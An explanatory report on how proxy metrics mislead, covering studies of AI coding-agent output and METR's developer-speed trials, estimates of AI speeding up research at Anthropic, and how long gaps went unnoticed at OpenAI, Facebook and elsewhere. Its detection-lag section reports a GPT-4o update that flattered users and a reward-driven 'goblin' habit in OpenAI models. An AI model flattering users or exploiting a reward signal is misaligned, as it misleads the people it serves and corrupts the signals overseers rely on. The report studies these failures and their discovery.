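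Evidence on defects is less settled. *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?* (Xia and Miller, 2026) tracked code that agents and humans added to 182 open-source projects over about a year. Later changes replaced or removed agents' lines about as often as humans'. But the rate of corrective changes, mostly bug fixes, was 49% higher for agents' code (uncertainty range: 5% to 112%). After 180 days, bug fixes had altered 4.0% of agents' lines and 2.7% of humans'. Agents also introduced serious security warnings at about 1.5 times the human rate per line.

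Such results depend heavily on how researchers measure them. In *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code*, Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026) reran five published study designs on 854,139 lines from 215 projects and could change each result by altering a single choice. For Xia and Miller's finding on corrective changes, that choice was the automated method for classifying later changes as bug fixes.

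Including copied and machine-generated files raised the share of human-written lines that someone later modified from 30% to 50%, while the share for agent-written lines stayed at 23%. Across 88 analyses, code from agents that a developer supervises, mostly Copilot, tended to last longer than human code. Code from Devin, a more autonomous agent, showed no reliable difference from human code.

Even a reliable measure of whether accepted code survives would still be a proxy for quality. People may change good code because they are building on it, and bad code may survive because nobody has looked at it.

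### Measuring agents that write whole changes

A coding agent can edit a dozen files before anyone sees the result, so there may be no single suggestion to accept. The nearest equivalent to an acceptance rate is the share of pull requests that projects merge. *Does AI-Assisted Coding Deliver?* (2025) cites a study in which maintainers merged 83.8% of 567 pull requests written with Anthropic's Claude Code. That figure can't be compared with Copilot's 27% acceptance rate, because a developer may have corrected the agent several times before submitting anything. The merge rate can also rise because reviewers check less.

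Cursor now tracks what it calls the Keep Rate, the fraction of an agent's changes that remain in the user's code after fixed intervals. Heule and Katz, in *Continually improving our agent harness*, write that the company also has a language model read users' replies. A user moving on to the next feature counts as a good sign, and a pasted error message counts as a bad one.

Measuring how much AI-written code users keep captures some of the rewriting that an acceptance rate misses, but it depends on users noticing what is wrong. In *SWE-chat* (2026), a collection of real sessions with coding agents, 59.4% of agent-written code ended up in users' saved changes. The figure was 65.0% for "vibe coding", in which people leave nearly all the writing to the agent. The researchers caution that the agents may have produced better code in those sessions, or the users may have checked it less.

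## Were developers who felt faster with AI in fact faster?

A programmer who accepts many AI suggestions may still take longer to finish the work. In early 2025, METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), a non-profit research institute, ran a randomised trial that timed experienced developers working with and without AI. The developers estimated that AI had cut their time by 20%, but their tasks took 19% longer with it.

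AI tools have improved a great deal since then, and developers are now probably faster with them. Nobody has a reliable figure for how much faster, partly because many developers no longer want to work without AI, even for an experiment.

### The early-2025 trial

For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), Becker, Rush and colleagues recruited 16 developers who regularly contributed to large open-source projects. The projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code, and the developers had worked on them for an average of five years. METR paid the developers $150 an hour.

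Each developer listed real tasks from their own project, such as bugs to fix, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin toss then determined whether they could use AI for that task. When AI was allowed, they could choose any tool or none, and most used Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, which were among the best models at the time. The developers recorded their screens and reported how long they worked, including time spent on changes reviewers asked for.

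The developers completed 246 tasks, which took two hours each on average. They were allowed to use AI on 136 of the tasks and not on the other 110. The table applies the results to a task that would take 100 minutes without AI.

| Who or what gave the figure | Change in time with AI | Minutes with AI |
|---|---|---|
| 34 economists, forecasting | −39% | 61 |
| 54 machine-learning experts, forecasting | −38% | 62 |
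| Developers, forecasting | −24% | 76 |
| Developers, looking back | −20% | 80 |
| Measured times | +19% | 119 |

The measured figure adjusts for difficulty, because the tasks with AI happened to be slightly harder. Without that adjustment, they took 34% longer.

Developers were fairly good at predicting which tasks would take longest. Their forecasts correlated with actual times at 0.64 when they could use AI and 0.59 when they couldn't. But they misjudged the effect of AI, and weeks of using it barely changed their minds. One likely reason is that a developer does each task only once and never sees how long it would have taken the other way. In the screen recordings, developers using AI spent less of their time writing code and searching for information, and more of it writing prompts, waiting and checking the results. Some said this took less effort, which is easy to mistake for taking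 less time.

The developers also reported the "measured" times themselves. Those who believed AI was saving them time would be more likely to underreport their time on AI tasks than to overreport it, which would make the slowdown look smaller.

### Why AI slowed them down

Becker and colleagues considered 21 possible explanations. They found some evidence for five, evidence against six and no clear answer on the rest. They describe this analysis as speculative, because dividing 246 tasks into smaller groups leaves few in each.

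One of the five factors is the developers' optimism about AI. They could choose not to use it, so if they had known it was slowing them down, they could have stopped, and the average effect would have been close to zero at worst. Their false impression of speed therefore probably contributed to the slowdown. Several developers also said they used AI more than was useful because they were in a study.

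The developers knew their projects very well, so AI had less to contribute. It slowed them down more on the kinds of task they had most experience with. On unfamiliar tasks, AI could help a lot. One developer, who was using Git hooks (scripts that run automatically when someone saves a change) for the first time, thought the work would have taken three hours longer without AI.

The other three explanations concern the AI's output. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of Cursor's proposed changes, and 56% said they often had to make major corrections to AI code. One developer wasted at least an hour trying to solve a problem with AI before deleting the result and starting again. The models did worse in large projects, and they had no access to information that nobody had written down, such as that an odd-looking line was needed for older data to work.

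The trial's small size is a fair objection. METR (2026) gives an uncertainty range of +2% to +39%, which barely excludes zero, and Becker and colleagues estimate that AI saved time for some of the 16 developers. People who relied heavily on AI may also have been less willing to take part.

Inexperience with the tools is a less convincing explanation. Only 44% of the developers had used Cursor before, but those developers slowed down by a similar amount, and performance did not clearly improve over the first 30 to 50 hours of use. A year of practice might still have made a difference.

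The trial also shows that counting lines of code can be misleading. With AI, developers wrote 47% more lines per hour of forecast work. Since the work took 19% longer than it would have without AI, they wrote very roughly 24% more lines per hour actually worked (1.47/1.19 ≈ 1.24). A company that measured lines per hour would have reported a gain from a tool that made the work take longer. Some of the extra code may have been useful, such as additional tests. But developers who said AI had led them to expand their tasks slowed down less than the others, so extra work doesn't seem to explain the slowdown.

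### Trials that found gains

Earlier experiments had mostly found that AI helps. Peng and colleagues (2023) found that programmers with GitHub Copilot finished writing a basic web server in JavaScript 56% faster than those without it. Paradis and colleagues (2024) found a 21% gain on a set task at a large company. Other researchers studied ordinary work. Gambacorta and colleagues (2024) counted the lines of code programmers wrote, and Cui and colleagues (2025) combined pull request counts from three field experiments at large companies.

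| Trial | Work | Result with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Peng and colleagues | One simple program, written from scratch | 56% faster |
| Paradis and colleagues | A set task | 21% faster |
| Gambacorta and colleagues | Ordinary work | 55% more lines of code |
| Cui and colleagues | Ordinary work | 26% more pull requests |
| Becker and colleagues | Developers' own tasks in projects they knew well | 19% slower |

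Better tools can't explain the earlier gains, because those trials mostly used weaker models than METR's did. The type of task probably explains much of the difference from Peng's result. Writing a basic web server requires no knowledge of existing code, and the models had probably seen many similar programs in training. Automatic tests decided when the work was finished, so nobody had to satisfy a demanding reviewer. Both results could be accurate, because the same tool could greatly speed up someone writing a small new program and slow down someone changing a million-line project they have maintained for five years.

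The field experiments studied real work, but they counted output, which AI can increase without making anyone more productive. If programmers split one of every four pull requests into two smaller ones, the count rises by 25% without any extra work. METR avoided this problem by having developers define each task before they knew whether they could use AI.

The gains at those companies may still have been real. Many programmers there knew their code less well than METR's developers did, and studies often find that AI helps less experienced workers more. A count of pull requests can also include useful work that nobody would have attempted without AI, whereas METR compared only the time taken on tasks already chosen.

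### Why the later trial is hard to interpret

METR began another trial in August 2025 and published the results the following February. The data covered more than 800 tasks from 57 developers. Ten had taken part in the earlier trial, and the other 47 came from a wider range of projects, some smaller and newer.

| Group | Change in time with AI | Uncertainty range |
|---|---|---|
| 16 developers, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
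| 10 returning developers, from August 2025 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| 47 new developers, from August 2025 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

A minus sign here means that AI saved time, but METR's phrase "a speedup of -18%" is easy to misread as a slowdown. The returning developers went from taking 19% longer with AI in the earlier trial to taking 18% less time, although *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI programming, describes their result as "essentially unchanged".

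Both of the new ranges include zero, so neither result is statistically significant. METR is more concerned that developers kept some of the most relevant tasks out of the trial. Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they had not submitted some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 hours without it.

To see how much this can matter, suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take 100 minutes without AI. AI saves 5 minutes on six of them and 60 minutes on the other four. Across all ten, it saves

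(6 × 5 + 4 × 60) / 1,000 = 27%.

If the developer submits only the first six tasks, the measured saving is 5%. Every comparison is properly randomised, but the trial leaves out the tasks on which AI helps most.

Some developers refused to take part, and those who expected the most from AI were the most likely to refuse. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which gave developers less reason to accept working without AI. Among those who joined, some were less likely to finish a task if they couldn't use AI, and one finished none of those tasks.

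Working time had also become harder to define. A developer may spend 5 minutes instructing an agent, then do something else for an hour while it works. AI looks very fast if the developer reports 5 minutes and slow if they report 65, and neither figure is obviously wrong.

METR concludes that AI probably sped up developers more in early 2026 than a year earlier, and that the true speedup was probably larger than its figures show. It calls the data "only very weak evidence" of how much larger.

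The refusals are evidence that developers believed AI saved them time. They alone don't prove that it did, since the developers in early 2025 also expected to save time and instead lost it. But those developers misjudged a difference of some tens of per cent. Someone who has done similar work with and without AI would be much less likely to misjudge whether a task takes 2 hours or 20.

### Faster at what?

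Even an accurate measure of speed can overstate how much a developer gains, because people choose different tasks once AI makes some of them cheap. In a note published in May, METR (2026) distinguishes three measures:

- **Speed on old tasks** compares how long the work someone did before AI would take with and without it.
- **Speed on new tasks** does the same for the work they choose now that they have AI.
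- **Value** compares how much their work is worth in the same amount of time.

Suppose an engineer works eight hours a day and takes an hour to write either a document or a pull request. Before AI, she writes four of each a day. AI then halves the time a pull request takes, so she writes four documents and eight pull requests.

With AI, her old tasks would take 6 hours instead of 8, a gain of 8/6, or 33%. Her new tasks would have taken 12 hours without AI instead of 8, a gain of 12/8, or 50%. If the value of her day is √(documents × pull requests), it rises from √(4 × 4) = 4 to √(4 × 8) ≈ 5.7, a gain of 41%.

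METR's other example starts with pull requests that take five hours each and drop to one.

| Measure | Pull requests twice as fast | Pull requests five times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| Speed on old tasks | +33% | +67% |
| Value | +41% | +124% |
| Speed on new tasks | +50% | +200% |

Value falls between the two measures of speed if people know how much AI helps with each task and divide their time accordingly. The developers in the early-2025 trial misjudged how much AI helped them, and someone who made the same mistake could spend more time on work that AI slows down.

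The gap becomes large when AI greatly reduces the time an unimportant task takes. A researcher might use AI to build an interactive dashboard in an hour instead of a week, but gain very little from the time saved because the project hardly needed a dashboard. METR uses the term "Cadillac task" for something a person does only because AI has made it quick.

In early 2026 METR surveyed 349 technical workers, including software engineers, academics and company founders, and asked separately about AI's effect on the speed and value of their work. One of the questions on value was how many copies of themselves without AI their team would need to hire to replace them. The median answer for speed was 3 times, while the medians for the three questions on value ranged from 1.4 to 2 times. These answers can be consistent. In the example where pull requests are five times as fast, the engineer is 3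 times as fast on her new tasks and produces 2.2 times the value.

The reported gains could still be too high. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, and those who had gained most from AI may have been more likely to reply. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains in value of any group, perhaps because they knew about the earlier trial. METR also examined seven people who had claimed gains of at least tenfold on two or more of the value questions. It could look at the public work of only two of them, and concluded that both had overstated their gains.

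Looking back at March 2025, the median respondent thought AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable. The early-2025 trial was running that month, and its developers were taking longer with AI. But the respondents and the trial's developers were different people doing different work, so the trial doesn't show that the respondents misremembered.

### Research at Anthropic

METR has also studied whether AI speeds up a whole company. Anthropic uses Claude to help develop new versions of Claude, and for a time some of its public evidence on whether this speeds up its work came from asking its staff. METR (2026) reviewed one of Anthropic's risk reports and argued that a staff survey in it provided little evidence, because the sample was small, the questions were too coarse, and people find such questions hard to answer accurately. Anthropic has also reported an eightfold rise in lines of code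 per engineer per day, but it acknowledges in *When AI builds itself* that this is almost certainly more than the true gain in productivity.

For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a small team spent eleven weeks examining internal data and interviewing staff. The team estimated how quickly the company's models were improving, but did not time engineers. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), scores on an index of benchmarks had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (uncertainty range 1.5 to 2.8). METR tentatively guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, and it was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change.

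This is better evidence than a survey, because a benchmark score doesn't depend on how productive the staff feel. But it is less certain than the single figure suggests. Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that other ways of analysing the benchmarks give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and that including other companies' models lowers the estimate to 1.4. The benchmarks consist of well-specified tasks, so they are a proxy for how useful the models are in messier work. Anthropic also removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that it could help competitors, so outsiders can't fully check the reasoning.

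The assessment doesn't say how much faster each researcher works. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, tries to work this out. She is on METR's staff but did not take part in the assessment. Training compute also improves models, so if its growth has not sped up, the rate of progress in algorithms must have more than doubled to double overall progress. She uses a range of 2 to 3 times. She then assumes that algorithmic progress depends equally on researchers' labour and on computing power for experiments:

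progress = √(labour × compute).

If compute stays the same, labour has to rise by the square of the gain in progress, so making progress 2 to 3 times faster takes 4 to 9 times as much labour. Cotra raises this to about 10 times because new ideas get harder to find as research speeds up. That is close to the 12 times that Anthropic staff have informally reported.

The match depends heavily on the assumed formula. If labour mattered more than compute, with an exponent of 0.7 instead of 0.5, a gain of 2 to 3 times in algorithmic progress would require only 2.7 to 4.8 times the labour, before allowing for ideas getting harder to find. Cotra calls her estimate very uncertain. It makes a large gain plausible, but it can't confirm the staff's reports of their own speed.

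### What remains of the 2025 result

The 19% slowdown comes from a trial in early 2025 and does not describe current tools. METR rates a model by how long a human expert would need for software tasks that it completes with about a 50% success rate. Dubach puts this figure at 60 minutes, or half the average length of the trial's tasks, for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one of the main models in the trial. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) puts it at about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 as of February 2026, with an uncertainty range of about 5 to 66 hours.

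Dubach argues that the gap between perceived and actual speed is more robust than the slowdown, and that "it replicates", but the evidence for that is thin. In its May 2026 survey report, METR said its own trial of 16 developers was the only study it knew of that had compared self-reports with measured results for the same people and the same quantity. Surveys tend to show larger gains than experiments, but most of the relevant surveys are more recent and cover better tools, so some of the difference may be real progress.

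The trial showed that skilled people can use a tool for weeks and still be wrong about whether it saves them time. Nobody has shown how common that error is or whether developers still make it. METR has considered assigning each developer to work entirely with or entirely without AI, which would stop people from withholding particular tasks from the trial. But developers who are unwilling to do half of their work without AI are even less likely to join a trial that might require them to do all of it without AI.

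## How long did these gaps go unnoticed, and what exposed them?

The developers in METR's first trial misjudged their tools for weeks, and companies have overlooked or tolerated gaps for years. The length of the delay depends on where one starts and stops counting. Four dates matter in any case:

1. Onset, when the proxy metric and the true objective came apart.
2. The first internal warning, when someone inside the company raised the problem.
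3. Recognition, when people with the power to change the system accepted that it had a problem.
4. Correction, when they changed the system enough to remove the problem.

Detection lag is how long a gap exists before anyone notices it. The delay between noticing a gap and correcting it is separate and usually has different causes.

### GPT-4o: five days or five months

OpenAI began rolling out its flattering update on 24 April 2025. By 27 April, three days later, it knew that something was wrong. It finished restoring the previous version around 29 April, about five days after the rollout began.

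But the problem predated the update. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in March, Sam Altman and other OpenAI leaders received puzzling emails from people who said that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had and was revealing mysteries of the universe. Altman asked a few lieutenants to look into it. The version that OpenAI restored in April dated from late March and also flattered users, and some of the emails may have been about an earlier version. The delay from the emails to August, when the less validating GPT-5 became the default, was about five months.

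The emails alone were weak evidence, since any company with hundreds of millions of users gets strange mail. OpenAI could have searched its conversations to see whether such exchanges were becoming more common, but at the time nobody was searching for signs of psychological distress. The company's investigations team was looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation material.

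### The dates side by side

| Case | Onset | First known internal warning | Recognition | Correction | What exposed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o update | 24 April 2025; wider fault by March | March 2025 (emails); testers before launch | 27 April 2025 | Update withdrawn 28–29 April; new default in August | User complaints, after OpenAI overrode staff doubts |
| Goblin reward | Unknown; habit visible by November 2025 | November 2025 | March 2026 | Personality retired mid-March 2026; reward removed by late April; later results unpublished | User complaints and a researcher's hunch, then a word count |
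| Facebook ranking | 2017 (emoji weights); January 2018 (wider change) | 2017 | April 2020 at the latest | Partial: spring 2020, September 2020, August 2021 | Staff analysis inside the company; a leak outside it |
| Coding assistants | Unknown | 2022 (GitHub's own study) | Unknown; by October 2025 at GitHub | Partial, by October 2025 at GitHub | GitHub's survey and usage data; an outside timed trial in 2025 |
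| Health-cost algorithm | Unknown; in use by 2013 | Unknown | 2019 | New target tested by 2019; date of any wider switch unknown | An outside study |

The health-cost records begin in 2013, so that gap went unnoticed for at least six years. The coding row combines two related problems: acceptance rate was a poor guide to how productive programmers felt, and programmers were poor judges of whether they were working faster. GitHub has not said when it realised that acceptance rate was inadequate.

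None of the five gaps was discovered because a routine metric got worse. OpenAI contrasts the goblins with ordinary model bugs, which show up as a falling test score or a spike in a training measurement. Routine monitoring can catch such problems, though, as it did with the needless questions from Cursor's coding agent.

### Facebook, 2017 to 2021

Facebook's delay is the best documented because so many of its internal papers have become public. Merrill and Oremus (2021), in *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'*, report that Facebook decided in 2017 to count an emoji reaction, including "angry", as five likes because it wanted to reverse a decline in how much people posted and talked to each other. The first warning came before anyone had measured any harm, when one employee asked, in a message that Nieman Lab (2021) reproduces, whether the weights would produce "a higher ratio of controversial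 than agreeable content".

In January 2018 Facebook made a proxy, "meaningful social interactions", the goal of its whole feed. Hagey and Horwitz (2021), in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, report that its data scientists surveyed users repeatedly that summer and found that many thought their feeds had got worse. Yet tests in August, within eight months of the change, showed that it had slowed the fall in comments and mostly increased the number of daily users.

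The survey was not conclusive, since Facebook's 100,000-person comparison of the old and new rankings found no difference in well-being. But such a comparison can't detect a change in what people post, because the same posts can reach users in both groups. Both feeds can then get worse while the difference between them stays small. That autumn Jonah Peretti, the head of the online publisher BuzzFeed, told Facebook that his staff felt "pressure to make bad content or underperform". In April 2019 two Facebook researchers reported that a Polish political party's social media team estimated its posts had gone from 50% to 80% negative because of the new algorithm.

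Staff also proposed fixes in 2019. One data scientist wanted to limit posts that reach people through long chains of resharing. Others found that angry reactions were much more frequent on misinformation and toxic posts, and suggested giving each emoji its own weight. At the last minute, managers dropped a plan to do this worldwide.

An existing safeguard was also failing. Facebook halved the scores of some posts that it judged harmful, but in 2019 a data scientist discovered that scores had no upper limit. An average post scored a few hundred, while a few scored as much as a billion and would still have scored 500 million after being halved. Dating the correction from when Facebook introduced its safeguards would therefore put it too early.

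In spring 2020 Facebook stopped boosting civic and health posts based on the comments and shares they were likely to get as people passed them along. Anna Stepanov, who led the team working on these problems, asked Mark Zuckerberg to extend the change to other topics. She wrote in a memo that he was open to testing it, but that "We wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact". MSI, or meaningful social interactions, was the metric the change was meant to correct, so Facebook would be judging the fix by theMSI score itself. If a metric counts furious arguments as valuable, reducing them will tend to lower it.

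Zuckerberg may have believed that losing interactions would harm users. But activity did not fall in at least one case, when Facebook cut the weight of the angry reaction to zero that September, about three years after the first warning. In August 2021 the company announced that it was expanding tests that gave less weight to how likely people were to comment on or share political posts.

The *Wall Street Journal* published its account the following month, and the *Washington Post* followed in October with documents that former employee Frances Haugen had disclosed to the US securities regulator. All three corrections in the table came before those articles. Outsiders learned of the gap from the leak, but Facebook's own staff had already found it and persuaded the company on some points.

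### What court documents add

Lawsuits have produced a second chronology, about well-being. It concerns how much people use Facebook and Instagram, so it can't show that the 2018 ranking change did harm. Much of it comes from *Plaintiffs’ Corrected Omnibus Opposition to Defendants’ Motions for Summary Judgment* (2025), a brief in which school districts suing Meta and other platforms chose quotations to support their case.

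According to the districts, Meta surveyed 20,000 American Facebook users in 2018 about "problematic use", which it defined as frequent guilt or loss of control combined with harm to sleep, relationships, parenting or productivity. The survey found severe problems in 3.1% of users and mild ones in 55%, and Zuckerberg received the results. Meta's published research gave 3.1% as an upper bound. In 2019 a survey of 42,000 people in several countries found problematic use in 12.5%. Meta had changed both the questions and the countries, so the two figures don't show that the problem was growing.

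At the end of 2019 Meta's researchers also designed a deactivation trial, called Project Mercury, with the survey company Nielsen. In pilot tests, people who stopped using Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety and loneliness. Meta had these results by September 2020 and ended the project. That December it told the US Senate, in reply to written questions, that it could not determine whether heavier use among teenage girls was correlated with signs of depression or anxiety. The pilot results quoted by the districts are not broken down by age or sex, so they don't directly contradict that answer. The Jakarta Post (2025) reported the pilot in November 2025, more than five years after Meta had the results.

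Meta's spokesman Andy Stone, quoted by Legal Reader, says the pilot was meant to find out whether its design could overcome participants' expectations, and that the study stopped because the design could not. That concern is legitimate because people who have read that Facebook is bad for them may expect to feel better without it. But Nick Clegg, then a senior Meta executive, asked colleagues whether expectations could account for the whole effect. The larger trial that Meta's researchers ran with academics that same autumn was better protected against this problem and also found a gain from leaving Facebook, so the pilot was probably right about the direction of the effect.

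In August 2026, a trial opened over US states' accusations that Meta hid research on teen social media addiction (The Irish Times, *US states accuse Meta of hiding research on teen social media addiction*, 2026). Later that month, Meta agreed to pay up to $16.8 billion and add child-safety measures (Clausen and Fernandez, *Meta agrees to settle social media addiction case for up to $16.8B*, 2026). The settlement resolved claims by 47 states and ended the trial without a decision on whether Meta had hidden the research.

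### How many people would it take to notice?

A platform might miss a small harm because it surveyed too few people. Suppose it randomly assigns *n* people to each of two versions and measures an outcome in standard deviations. The standard error of the difference between the two averages is √(2/*n*). To have an 80% chance of a significant result at the 5% level, the true difference *d* has to be 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80 standard errors, so

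*n* = 2 × 2.80² / *d*² ≈ 15.7 / *d*².

| Effect measured in an earlier study | Size (SD) | People needed per group |
|---|---|---|
| Leaving Facebook, on emotional state | 0.06 | 4,400 |
| Engagement ranking, on wanting to see the political posts shown | 0.18 | 480 |
| Sycophantic chatbot, on satisfaction with real social contact | 0.20 | 390 |

The formula counts independent people, so one person who rates twenty posts counts once. Recruitment can also be slow. At the 2020 Facebook trial's rate of one participant per 500 invitations, recruiting 8,800 people would take 4.4 million invitations, or about 0.15% of Facebook's nearly three billion users in 2021. Meta could send that many, though few academics could.

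Meta was already running surveys large enough to compare two versions of the feed. If it had randomly split the 42,000 people in its 2019 survey between the two versions, it could have detected a difference of 0.027 standard deviations, less than half the effect of leaving Facebook.

A harm that builds slowly takes a larger or longer test to detect. On Pandora, the effect of extra advertisements on listening was at first only two-sevenths of its eventual size. If a harm of 0.06 SD built up in the same way, an early test would have to detect 0.017 SD, which takes about 53,000 people per group. A big platform can run a test that size. But adding people doesn't help if the early effect is in the opposite direction from the long-term one. When Facebook cut back its notifications, time spent fell before it rose.

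Averages can also hide severe harm to a few people. After GPT-5's release, OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. Detecting a doubling of that rate would require about 34,000 people in each test group and a reliable way to recognise the signs. OpenAI describes its A/B tests as covering "a small number of our users", which may have been too few, though 34,000 is only about 0.004% of its 800 million weekly users.

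### Not asking, not acting, or slow harm

Sample size was therefore not the main obstacle, at least for the large platforms.

Nobody seems to have checked earlier whether the health-cost algorithm's scores matched how sick patients were. The hospital already had the costs, scores and diagnoses, so the researchers only had to compare them. A health system could have done the same in any year that it used the software. Sellers of coding assistants did study productivity, but mostly by asking programmers how productive they felt. A timed trial is harder to run than a survey, though METR ran one with 16 developers.

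Facebook checked for a gap early and repeatedly. The delay came mostly from its failure to act, though the harm also developed slowly because publishers and political parties took months to learn what the new formula rewarded. By 2019 staff had identified a plausible cause and several possible remedies, some of which took another year or more to introduce.

Both problems occurred in a single OpenAI launch. No formal check covered sycophancy, and managers trusted the A/B test over their testers' doubts. Trusting the test was a mistake in hindsight, but a company that held back every update some tester disliked would release very little. OpenAI later promised to let qualitative judgements block a launch even when the numbers look good, which will help only if its testers' doubts are right more often than not.

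OpenAI's four-month delay in finding the cause of the goblin habit mattered because GPT-5.5 was already in training by the time the company found it. This is still the easiest of the delays to excuse, since the habit looked harmless when OpenAI first measured it.

### An ordinary fault for comparison

Some delay in finding a fault is normal even when no proxy is involved. In September 2025 Anthropic reported that three overlapping faults in the systems that run Claude had made some of its answers worse. The first began on 5 August and sent a small share of requests to servers configured for a different purpose. A routine change on 29 August made the misrouting much more common, and Anthropic deployed a fix on 4 September, 30 days after the fault began. Anthropic's tests had not detected the decline, and users' reports were confusing because the faults affected different people in different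 ways.

Those 30 days are six times as long as the GPT-4o update lasted, so a delay of a few weeks is poor evidence that a misleading metric hid a problem. The GPT-4o update differed in that its test results looked better than the old model's, which gave OpenAI a reason to launch it. A company has no such reason to accept worse answers from misrouted requests, and once engineers find the fault, they can fix it without having to justify a lower score on a metric the company values.

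### The gaps nobody has found

The table includes only gaps that somebody discovered, which makes typical delays look shorter than they are. Suppose 100 gaps open on the same day. People find 50 of them after one month and the other 50 at a steady rate over ten years. After three years, a list of known cases contains all 50 quick ones and 15 slow ones, with an average delay of about five months, compared with about 30 months for all 100.

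Published cases also overrepresent long delays, because companies rarely write about a bad metric they caught before launch or fixed within a day, while a delay of several years makes news. Nobody knows whether this bias is larger than the opposite one.

The "unknown" entries have a similar problem. No internal warning about the health-cost algorithm is known, but its maker's emails have not leaked, so there may have been one. Before 2021, outsiders would have had to write "unknown" for Facebook too. *Mountains of Evidence*, published in After Babel, a newsletter founded by the social media critic Jonathan Haidt, announces a catalogue of 31 internal Meta studies, all of which became public through whistleblowers or litigation. Whistleblowers and litigants tend to release studies that make a company look bad, so the catalogue is a poor guide to what Meta's research found on average.

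There is even less to find when a company never does the research. A philosopher quoted in Heer's *Meta Executives Met to ‘Get the Academic Community to Disavow’ Jonathan Haidt* (2026) says that more Meta documents came out in October 2026, after a judge rejected the company's claim that they were privileged. Law360's *Meta Docs Reveal Plan To Discredit Teen-Harm Critic Haidt* reports that the documents show Meta rebuffing internal efforts to study its effects on teenagers' health.

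To estimate how common these gaps are, researchers would have to pick proxy metrics at random from those in use, without waiting for complaints, and measure the objective behind each one. If they checked 30 metrics with tests sensitive enough to find any important gap, and found none, they could be 95% confident that fewer than about one in ten metrics in use had such a gap.
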